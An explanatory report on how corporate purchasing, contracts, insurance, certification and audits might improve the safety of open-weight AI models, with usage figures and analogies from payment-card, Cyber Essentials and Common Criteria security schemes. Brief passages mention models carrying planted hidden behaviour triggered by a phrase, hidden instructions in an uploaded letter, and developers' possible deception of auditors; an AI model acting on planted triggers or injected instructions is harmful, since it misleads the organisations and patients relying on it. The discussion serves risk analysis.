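# Can corporate buyers make open-weight AI models safer?

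## What a company acquires when it uses an open-weight model

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Companies use such models to write code, summarize documents and answer customers, usually because they cost less than the models OpenAI or Anthropic sell through their own services and can run on a company's own machines. Often nobody pays the developer. In many industries, large customers make products safer by inspecting suppliers, asking for certificates and insisting on contract clauses, and their insurers may require more. Whether that pressure can work on open-weight models depends first on what a company gets when it uses one, and from whom.

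### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model is a mathematical function that converts text to numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word, and the unit the industry uses to measure and bill usage). The weights are the billions of numbers in those layers. They start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in an enormous collection of text and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. The weights determine nearly everything the finished model can do, including any behaviors the developer trained into it afterwards, such as refusing certain requests. Nobody can identify those behaviors by reading the weights the way a programmer reads source code.

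The weights file needs separate software to load and run it, as *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the US law firm Cooley, explains. A company with that software and suitable hardware can run the model without telling anyone and can change it as it likes. The main way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on the company's own examples. A company can also merge two models by combining their weights, or compress a model by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these changes produces a derivative model. Fine-tuning can leave a model safer or less safe, depending on the aims and methods of whoever does it, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by the policy researchers Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang. The paper came out of a 2024 workshop that the non-profit Partnership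 on AI held with GitHub, the code-sharing site.

With a closed model, the provider keeps the weights and customers send their text to it through a programming interface (API). The provider can watch how people use the model, block an abusive customer, and fix a fault for everyone at once. A developer that has published weights can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded, and a fault stays in each copy until its holder replaces it. However, a downloaded model stays as it was when the company tested it, whereas a closed provider can change or retire a model that its customers rely on.

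"Open-weight" also means less than "open-source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a standard licence that gives broad rights to use, modify and pass it on. Cooley warns that open-weight licences are increasingly written for a single model and may limit commercial use or redistribution. The training data is usually missing too. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, a browser maker that campaigns for openness, compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. A company can read an open-source program's code to find out why it misbehaves, but with a weights file it can mostly only try inputs and watch what comes out. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, puts the number of models on Hugging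 Face, the main public site for sharing them, at over two million, but cautions that public availability does not necessarily mean meaningful openness.

### Three ways to get one

The first way is to download the files and run them. The only agreement is the licence, which the company accepts without negotiation and which typically obliges the company far more than the developer. The company can change the model freely and keep its data in-house. It also runs every safeguard. Cooley says an organization hosting its own model takes on jobs that include controlling access, monitoring use, filtering inappropriate content and fixing security holes. The company must also check where the file came from, since someone may have altered the copy on a public site, and a malicious file can carry ordinary malware.

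A company can instead rent access from a host, which runs the model on its own servers and charges by the token. The company then has a contract with the host, which may cover security, support and data handling. Because the host holds the weights, it decides which version to serve and how far to compress it, so two hosts can offer a model under the same name and return somewhat different answers. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model and then run the result for them. The host and the customer share the work of safeguarding the model. Srikumar and colleagues observe that a host can monitor use much as the maker of an application can, but the host does not know what its customer has connected the model to or who reads the answers.

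The third way is to buy a product with the model inside. The vendor chooses and alters the model and builds most of the safeguards around it. The customer controls little beyond who may use the product and what data it can see. Often the vendor relies on other companies in turn. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model and used infrastructure from Fireworks, a host, while training it further. A business that buys Cursor for its programmers has a contract only with Cursor's maker and may never have decided to use an open-weight model.

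### A hospital group's billing assistant

A hypothetical example helps distinguish these arrangements. A hospital group wants an assistant on its patient website to answer frequent questions about bills, such as why a scan cost so much, what the insurer has paid and whether patients can pay in instalments. It downloads an open-weight model from a public site and, with a contractor's help, fine-tunes it on several thousand past exchanges between patients and billing staff. It then runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers and connects it to the accounts system so that the assistant can look up balances.

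The hospital group's choice is plausible. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, told Kulp (*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, 2026) that heavily regulated businesses such as healthcare are one of the two groups most drawn to open models, because they need to keep data on their own premises. Business spending on AI has also lately shifted toward customer service. Kharazian (*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026) reported that support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that the expense platform Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Fine-tuning is less common. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers did post-training (any further training after a model's main run, including fine-tuning) in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. Of those who did, 91% relied on outside partners, which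 is why the hospital group has a contractor.

The assistant might show one patient another's bill, or promise a discount the hospital does not give. A patient might mention chest pain while asking about an invoice and get a chatty reply when a nurse should have stepped in. Someone might upload an insurance letter with hidden instructions to the model. Someone might also have planted behaviour in the model before the hospital downloaded it. If the group had rented the same model from a host, it would face most of these risks and would also be sending patients' questions to another company. If it had bought a finished billing assistant, a vendor would have done the fine-tuning, and the group might not know which model it was using.

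### Three kinds of safety property

A safety property is a feature of a model or system that somebody can state and test. Some of these properties are in the weights. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon because its developer trained it to, or it may lack the knowledge because the developer filtered it out of the training data. It should also be free of hidden behaviour, such as acting normally until a particular phrase appears and then doing something else. A buyer can test refusals in an afternoon by trying forbidden requests, though a clever rewording may still get through. Testing for missing knowledge takes more work, because the tester has to try to draw it out or train it back in. Hidden behaviour is the hardest to test for, since the tester does not know which phrase to try. Whoever holds the weights can also change them, so a property the developer put there may not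 survive the buyer's fine-tuning.

Other properties belong to the system around the model. The hospital group can add a filter that catches medical questions and passes them to staff. It can build the connection to the accounts system so that the assistant receives only the records of the patient who has logged in, so even a badly behaved model cannot reveal another patient's bill. It can also log every conversation. These safeguards work on any model, closed or open, and whoever runs the system can switch them off. Watermarking, which leaves a statistical trace in AI-written text so that others can recognize it, is another example. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023, later expanded to cover companies that adapt and host models) notes that a provider can add a watermark as its service generates the text, but that anyone running an open model can leave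 that step out.

The remaining properties belong to the organization: whether it tests the assistant before launch and after each change, whether someone reads the logs, who is called if the assistant misquotes four hundred bills on a Sunday, and whether that person has the authority to turn it off. These matter because no filter catches everything, and the harm from a failure depends heavily on how soon somebody notices it.

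Partnership on AI divides the work roughly along these lines. It gives developers the main responsibility for filtering training data and for safety evaluations. Hosts moderate the models they carry, and companies that adapt models or build applications on them add safeguards for the particular use. The hospital group downloaded and fine-tuned a model, so it is both an adapter and an application builder, and it has no host to share the work with. Srikumar and colleagues caution that when so many parties share the work, some of it goes undone.

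### The buyer's instruments

Most of the tools companies use to make demands of suppliers predate AI. Due diligence is the checking a buyer does before it relies on a supplier or component. For the hospital group, this means reading the licence, finding out who trained the model, confirming that the file matches the one the developer released, and trying the model on test questions. Some buyers also request a model bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and components that went into a product.

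A vendor questionnaire is a standard list of questions that a supplier answers about its own security and governance. The hospital group could send one to its contractor, or to the vendor of a finished assistant. A large buyer may send the same list to hundreds of suppliers, which keeps the cost down but also means the questions are general.

A buyer can use a contract to require notice before a vendor swaps the underlying model, or to make payment depend on the system passing an acceptance test agreed in advance. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses. Cooley notes that a company hosting its own open-weight model may have to do without one.

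In certification, an accredited outside body examines an organization or product and confirms that it meets a standard. The relevant international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI. A buyer can require bidders to have a certificate instead of doing the examination itself.

Insurance affects the buyer as well as the seller. Before covering the hospital group against claims over its assistant, an insurer assesses the risk, a process called underwriting. It may then ask for precautions, charge more, refuse cover or add an exclusion, a term stating which losses it will not pay. The hospital group can also require its contractor to carry insurance, in which case the contractor must satisfy an underwriter too.

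### How far businesses use these models

Figures for business use of open-weight models in the second half of 2026 range from about 4% to more than half, depending mostly on whether they are shares of firms, tokens or dollars.

The most useful count of firms comes from Ramp, which sells neither models nor hosting and can see what its business customers in the United States pay for. It counts those that pay for a model-serving platform, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, many of them open-weight. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts their share of AI-spending businesses at 4.5% in January and 5.8% in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts it at 6.4% by August, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. Ramp thinks the share using open-weight models is probably lower, because these platforms carry closed models too. But the count also misses companies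 that run a downloaded model on their own servers or buy a product with a model inside, so it would not include the hospital group.

The firms Ramp does see spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for the median AI-spending business, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that companies buying AI for the first time still go to the American model companies.

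The polling firm Morning Consult questioned about 400 American business decision-makers in September for a survey by Menlo. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports the survey's finding that, over a year, open models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens American enterprises used but fell from 6% to 4% of their spending on models. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed ones about $0.70, so open models' 19% of the tokens comes to roughly 4% of the bill. Menlo has a stake in the comparison because it has invested in Anthropic, whose models are closed, but its figures for token use and spending are consistent with these prices.

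Companies that route traffic to AI models report far higher shares for open-weight models. Databricks, a data company, reported that open-weight models rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). Those figures cover the more than 10,000 organizations that use Databricks' own gateway, according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August on the gateway of Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Both companies profit when customers spread their work over many models, and their customers already do so. The figures are good evidence of a fast rise among technically able firms but poor evidence about the typical company.

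Accounts from inside businesses suggest that many are trying open-weight models but fewer rely on them. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, described the growth to Kulp in August as "marginal but meaningful", and Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, said he did not yet see clients using these models at scale. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models, more than used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about model portfolios expected more open-weight AI use (EconoTimes, *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use*, 2026).

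Some companies have already moved work to open-weight models. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, the default for all its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models accounted for 89% of what American enterprises spent on open models, and Kimi alone accounted for 61%. Buyers who like the price do not always know what to do about the models' origin. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security software company Tanium, told Kulp that the Chinese models tend to perform better, but that she did not know whether Tanium wanted to offer them to its customers.

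## Three views of what buyers can achieve

When a company such as Tanium hesitates over a cheap model, a supplier may lose a customer. Some researchers think that enough of this hesitation could make AI safer with fairly little help from government. Many security specialists think buyers can protect their own systems but have hardly any influence over the models. Sceptics of both views expect purchasing departments to collect paperwork and then choose the lowest price. Most arguments for markets and for regulation are about AI in general, so they need some adjusting for models that companies download for free.

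### The case that markets can govern AI

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that AI suppliers have to respond to their customers' worries about risk even if no regulator catches them, because they lose sales if they don't. According to the paper, large companies hold back from AI partly because they cannot measure its risks, which they treat as business risks because a failure in an important operation costs them money. To win these customers, suppliers can make their products less risky or take on some of the risk themselves, and the paper notes that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A supplier that can show it is safer should also get capital and insurance on better terms, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it.

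The paper describes four mechanisms that turn concern about risk into pressure on companies. Insurers charge more for riskier conduct. When premiums on commercial property rose, some owners put on new roofs to get better terms. Auditors uncover information that a seller might not disclose. Zoom, for example, hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group after coming under scrutiny for weak encryption, and then improved it. Big customers set requirements for their suppliers, as Walmart and Apple do on labour conditions and product quality, and as NASA did with the Apollo contractors. The fourth mechanism is due diligence, which here means the checks investors make before putting money into a company, rather than the checks a hospital makes on its contractor. The paper credits investors with pushing BP to disclose its liabilities and improve its safety practices after the Deepwater Horizon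 oil spill of 2010.

These cases make the argument plausible, though Zoom and BP changed only after their failures became public. Each company also had something to lose, such as a contract, its customers or its investors' confidence. A developer that gives its weights away may have nothing comparable to lose if the businesses using them are dissatisfied.

The paper uses a formula to describe how a company weighs a risky investment:

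RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, the average of all possible financial results, weighted by likelihood. σ(X) is the standard deviation, a measure of how far results tend to fall from that average. λ (lambda) is a number that increases with the company's aversion to risk. RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is the guaranteed sum that the company would consider as good as the gamble.

Suppose the hospital group can choose between two models for its billing assistant. The cheap one would save $500,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $400,000, because it sometimes misquotes bills and staff have to correct them. The other costs more to run and would save $450,000, with a standard deviation of $150,000. If λ is 0.3, the cheap model is worth $380,000 to the group and the steadier one $405,000, so the group picks the steadier one. If λ is 0.1, the values are $460,000 and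 $435,000, so it picks the cheap one. The choice changes at λ = 0.2. A vendor that wants the hospital's business therefore has a reason to test its model and fix faults, which lowers the standard deviation. That reason is weaker when buyers worry less about risk, and according to the paper, λ is low during periods of hype.

The paper also lets λ, the buyer's risk aversion, vary with information asymmetry, the gap I between what sellers know and what everyone else knows. Its equation is λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI), where λ₀ is the buyer's risk aversion when there is no gap. As the gap grows, a positive s makes the buyer more cautious and a negative s makes the buyer less cautious. The paper plots the curve for s = 0.5 and s = −0.5. If the hospital group starts at 0.3 and I is 1, the positive value raises λ to about 0.49, and the group still buys the steadier model. The negative value lowers λ to about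 0.18, and the group buys the cheap one. The case for markets therefore depends on buyers becoming more cautious when they know little, and the paper accepts that some will do the opposite.

Their remedy is standardized disclosure. Developers would report information such as data sources, intended model behaviour and adversarial test results in a common format, so that purchasers and insurers without AI expertise could compare developers. The authors want to avoid the problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) funds, where inconsistent measures let companies get away with superficial compliance. For open-source work, they suggest that companies document what they release, disclose potentially harmful uses and set clear licensing policies. They do not explain who would report on a model that third parties have altered.

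The formula also leaves out harm to others, as its authors acknowledge. E(X) counts only the decision-maker's private returns unless someone explicitly adds the effects on others. If a patient mentions chest pain, gets a chatty reply and never complains, the hospital's figures do not change. They also do not change if someone else commits fraud with the same downloaded model. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

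Advocates of insurance have an answer to part of this. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of house fires. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from that and so spends too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers most of the street pays out less when a fire doesn't spread, so it has a reason to require brick walls. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but did the research before joining. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that insurers want AI to spread because it gives them a new market, and that they make money by measuring and managing its risks.

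Insurers can also put pressure on companies by refusing to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many American businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden, but criticizes insurers for excluding AI instead of setting standards for it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, arguing that an industry that cannot get cover has a strong reason to develop clearer safety standards. Both arguments depend on someone being legally liable when AI causes harm. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so it has little interest in harms nobody can sue over. Legal researchers commenting for the Institute for Law & AI on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned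 that insurance probably will not work without liability.

### The case that buyers can secure only their own systems

The security specialists hold that whoever has a model's weights must supply the controls. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to the guidance, as quoted by Markovic (2026) in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." The risk also depends on how a company uses the model and what safeguards surround it. Once the weights are public, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

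This leaves buyers in a stronger position than it may seem, because they can secure a system without any bargaining power. A firm of ten people can decide this week which records a model may read, whereas pressing a developer in another country could take years and fail. The firm can also test its own system instead of relying on a supplier's signed assurances, and it can keep most of the safeguards if it later replaces the model.

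Other security specialists agree. Tarre (2026), in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls*, reports that many now see the main weaknesses in how companies deploy and control AI systems. The article covers NVIDIA's launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology and security organizations that favours open models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that safe use depends on people being able to understand and secure what they run, and that open weights are central to this. NVIDIA sells the chips companies need to run models themselves, and Microsoft sells security products, so both stand to gain if businesses take on the work. But the main premise does not depend on trusting either company, because a developer cannot monitor a copy on somebody else's server.

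The weaker premise is that buyers will follow the guidance. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) says that organizations are turning to open-weight models for cost, privacy and control, and that many of them are not addressing the risks. Even a company that follows all the guidance protects only the people its own system affects. The hospital group's filter for medical questions does not protect patients of a clinic across town that runs the same model without one.

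### The case that purchasing produces documents

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, does not expect buyers to do that work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his prediction that companies and utilities will keep neglecting security and safety for the sake of "a lower front end cost". He was commenting on a congressional report about American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that had built Chinese open-weight models into their products. This is one expert's remark, and he was worried about dependence on China as well as safety. Still, the incentive he describes is easy to understand, because a buyer saves money immediately by choosing a cheap open model, while the harm may come years later or fall on someone else.

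Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, give a fuller argument in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Anyone who wants to reward safety must be able to tell a safe firm from an unsafe one, which they argue is very hard with AI. Companies rarely have to report harms, so there are few records to learn from, and the technology changes so fast that old records soon become misleading. Experts disagree about which safeguards work. Checking a system properly takes specialists whom most insurers do not employ, and insurers competing for business are reluctant to pay for it. Cyber insurers faced the same difficulties and mostly settled for questionnaires, then set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security saved little. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that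 insurers might require symbolic safeguards that help a customer in court without making its AI any safer.

They were writing about insurers and the companies that build or use AI, not hospital purchasing departments. But if an insurer with its own money at risk accepts a questionnaire, a purchasing department probably will too.

*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what buyers receive when they use the AI FactSheet, 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of American state and local governments wrote for AI vendors. The study draws on 39 completed sheets and interviews with 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten in government. Agencies often wanted the sheets for judging risk, but vendors often saw them as marketing or a low-risk chore. The vendors' answers frequently lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that agencies needed to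 make a decision. The coalition mainly checked whether sheets were complete, leaving each government to judge the quality of the answers.

That supports the sceptics, but only for one kind of document. The FactSheet is public and vendors fill it in voluntarily, so a frank answer can help a competitor or a future plaintiff. A contract that withholds payment until the system passes a test gives the vendor different reasons to act. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that the sheets helped start conversations between buyers and vendors, which might lead to proper testing.

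Outside certification may not solve the problem. Several recent American schemes would rely on private bodies to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developers would typically choose and pay those bodies, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, so it agrees with the sceptics that paid certifiers are hard to trust but still relies on insurers to judge risk.

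Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules imposed before harm occurs are likely to bring large changes in how firms audit, test and protect their AI. They want governments to start by requiring companies to report harms and run audits and tests. They admit that regulators will struggle for many of the same reasons as insurers, and someone would still have to know which tests are worth running.

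### Auditing as a middle ground

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) agree with the first camp that markets can reward safety and with the sceptics that companies should not assess their own safety. They want independent auditors to check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models, using information that those companies do not publish. Customers could then rely on a shared assessment instead of attempting their own, which would most help businesses with little AI expertise. Careful developers would also benefit, because without audits they pay for safety work while careless rivals make similar claims at lower cost, and buyers cannot tell them apart.

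Audits would vary in depth, so the paper proposes four levels of assurance to show how far readers can trust a given audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but this is not yet feasible. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

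They doubt that customers alone will bring this about. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not put business customers first, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They write that it is unclear how much market discipline can achieve without binding requirements. As a compromise, they suggest that governments require audits before buying AI, especially for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. This would still leave gaps, because not every developer sells to governments, and they discuss a wider legal mandate as a more comprehensive option.

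The paper also gives a reason not to leave safety to deploying companies. It concentrates on developers because an improvement in a model benefits every application built on it, and it argues that an audit of a company that uses a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model itself. But its framework is restricted to closed-weight models, and the paper says that only part of it applies to open ones, where outsiders have different access and the safeguards differ. The paper also says an audit's findings should lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, which could happen to an open-weight model the first time a customer fine-tunes it. Outsiders can still examine a developer's work before release. The paper cites a third-party review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

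### Five conditions for changing a model

These disagreements are about five conditions that a buyer's demand must meet to change a model. A demand that doesn't meet all five may still make the buyer's own system safer.

A buyer's demand has to bind someone. The hospital group has a contract with the contractor that fine-tunes its model, but only a one-sided licence from the developer whose weights it downloaded.

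Both sides must also be able to state the property and check it. "The assistant must not reveal another patient's balance in any of 1,000 attempts" gives the contractor a target and the hospital a ground for withholding payment, while "The assistant must be safe" is too vague to settle a dispute. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials and add technical checks in proportion to the risk, so that they don't rely entirely on the supplier's list.

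The safety property also has to survive customization. Suppose the developer trained the model to refer people with chest pain to a doctor, and the contractor's fine-tuning on billing conversations weakens that behavior. The developer's test results would still be accurate for the original model, but the hospital could learn little from them about its own version.

The party that could have prevented a failure also has to pay for it. Trout's best historical example is workplace injury in the United States, where the law in the 1910s clearly made employers liable, and their insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Between 1926 and 1945, better technology and safety practices halved injury rates. If the hospital's assistant fails because of a flaw in how the developer trained the model, however, the hospital pays and the developer may lose nothing.

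The last condition is that enough of the model's users are buyers. A developer may change its next release to keep large customers, but people who download the model for free can keep using the old version, and some of them will have deliberately removed its safeguards.

Nobody in this debate has addressed all five conditions for open-weight models, so some of the answers below extrapolate from what the participants wrote.

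| Condition | Markets can govern AI | Buyers can secure only their own systems | Purchasing produces documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand binds someone | Yes, if the model comes through a vendor or host that wants the contract. | The buyer can bind its own staff and contractors, but not the developer of a downloaded file. | Contracts bind vendors to supply paperwork. Binding developers takes a law. |
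| Both sides can state and check the property | Yes, once developers report risks in a standard form and auditors verify the reports. | The buyer can test its own system and confirm where a file came from, but cannot rule out hidden behaviour. | Rarely. Buyers accept a supplier's answers because they lack the expertise to check them. |
| The property survives customization | Vendors will test again after each change if customers will pay for it. | Often not, so the buyer should put safeguards around the model and retest after every change. | Nobody will update the paperwork after a change unless a rule requires it. |
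| Failure costs the party able to prevent it | Yes, through lost sales, indemnities and higher premiums. | Yes for the deployed system, since the deploying company controls the safeguards and suffers many of the losses. No for the model. | Seldom. Premiums barely reward careful firms, and insurers help their customers limit liability. |
| Enough users are buyers | Large customers can set standards that suppliers then apply to everyone. | No. Each buyer protects its own users, and anyone else can run the model without safeguards. | No. Most buyers follow price, and purchasing rules do not touch people who buy nothing. |

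## How buyers' demands changed the security of commercial software

Large customers were making demands about software security long before they worried about AI models, and there are measurements of what some of those demands achieved. Commercial software is easier for buyers to influence than an open-weight model, because its seller can lose the sale. A kind of demand that did little for the security of commercial software will probably do even less for a model that companies download for free.

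### The card networks' rules

Any business that takes card payments has to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks write this private standard into their contracts with banks, and the banks write it into their contracts with shops. Its twelve requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over the internet, limiting which staff can see them, and regularly testing network security. The largest merchants undergo a full assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. If a shop doesn't comply, the card networks can fine its bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. As a last resort, the shop can lose the ability to take cards.

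The best public figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells PCI DSS assessments. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* draws on interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the organizations had passed an earlier assessment, so the interim check shows whether they kept their controls (the individual security measures) working in between. The share with every control in place was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 14.3% in 2023. Verizon attributes part of the latest fall to the work of moving to a new version of the standard, and the 2023 sample, judging by its percentages, was only about 63 organizations, so the exact trend is unreliable. Still, in each year from 2018 on, fewer than half of the organizations had every control in place.

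The measure is strict, because one missing control counts as a failure. On average, the organizations lacked only 4.5% of the required controls in 2023, and the figure never rose above 7.7% between 2015 and 2023. In 2023, 90.5% of organizations had every required control in place for encrypting card data in transit, but only 47.6% did for regular security testing. Testing has more controls to fail, which explains some of the difference, but it also had the highest share of controls missing, at 9.1% against 3.3% for encryption. Encryption keeps working once a company sets it up, whereas tests have to be repeated. Verizon complains that many organizations took a "fire and forget" approach, installing controls and never checking how well they worked.

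It is harder to establish whether the standard prevents theft. Its defenders can cite Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017), which covers nearly 300 card-data breaches that the company investigated between 2010 and 2016. None of the victims was fully compliant at the time. An earlier Verizon report had found 22% of organizations fully compliant, according to Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low*, so if compliance made no difference, around sixty of the victims should have been compliant. But investigators who arrive after a theft look for whatever went wrong, and with so many controls to check, they will nearly always find one missing. The finding is therefore good evidence that lapses help thieves but much weaker evidence that the standard stops companies from lapsing. *Payment Security Insights with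 EUCM Speaker Chris Novak*, on the PCI Security Standards Council's own blog, similarly warns that companies that achieve compliance do not necessarily have more effective controls, because many lack the skills to design them.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme grew out of break-ins at several large organizations, which a forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had investigated. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. The government launched a certificate for these controls in 2014 and soon made it a condition of winning certain government contracts, mainly those involving personal information.

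The certificate comes at two levels and lasts a year. For the basic level, a company completes an online assessment, a board member approves the answers, and an outside certification body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the company's systems.

Purchasing rules drove part of the take-up of Cyber Essentials. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's science and technology department commissioned from the research firm Pye Tait, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% of whom gave a requirement in government contracts as the main reason they first certified. Certificates rose from 500 a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. Some private buyers also set this requirement, with 15% of holders making the certificate compulsory for their own suppliers. The wealth manager St James's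 Place mandates the Plus version, according to the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government.

The evidence that the controls themselves work is fairly good. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet, while none were mitigated without them. But the study measured vulnerabilities, and a firm may have many of them without being attacked.

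Officials prefer a different number, based on insurance claims. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's anniversary, the UK's cyber security minister said that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make a claim and that the government could now "prove" the scheme worked. Anne W traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification, but doesn't say how many claims it is based on. An earlier figure, 80% fewer claims, came from the NCSC's 2023 annual review. DSIT explains that it used claims from 2022 and compared certified organizations with others that held the same policy but no certificate. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the free cover pays up to £25,000 and goes to organizations with a turnover under £20 million that certify the whole business and opt in. The 92% figure therefore describes small claims by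 smaller firms and does not measure attacks on the country's large companies.

The harder problem is self-selection, since careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose certification has no effect on security, and careful firms make 2 claims a year per 1,000 firms while careless ones make 10. If nine in ten certified firms are careful but only two in ten uncertified firms are, certified firms make 2.8 claims per 1,000 and uncertified firms make 8.4, a difference of 67%. For selection alone to produce a 92% gap, careful firms would have to make claims less than a twelfth as often as careless ones. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably account for some of the difference, but the 92% figure isn't enough to tell how much.

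DSIT's evaluators were more cautious than the minister. They did not try to count attacks, because attacks are infrequent and companies are reluctant to report them. They also note that certificate holders thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls anyway, and that such organizations may have been security-minded to begin with. This last concern applies less to firms that certified only to win a contract. Buyers would learn more from comparing those firms' insurance claims with those of uncertified firms bidding for similar work than from the 92% figure.

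The minister also said that organizations requiring the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, which DSIT published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### Laboratory tests for products

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) certifies products instead of companies, and governments rely on it when they buy firewalls, routers and operating systems. The United States requires it for national security systems. The vendor lists its claims about the product in a document called a Security Target, and an accredited laboratory tests the product against them. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognize the resulting certificates, and a vendor without one may be unable to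 sell to those governments. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

*SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, describes what happens during testing. A vendor may claim that its device supports twelve cipher suites (sets of encryption methods), but the evaluator connects to it and finds nine. Or the device may accept a security certificate that the evaluator has deliberately broken. If a required feature is missing, the evaluation pauses until the vendor ships new software, renegotiates its claims or gives up. So a laboratory can force a change in a product, which a questionnaire rarely does.

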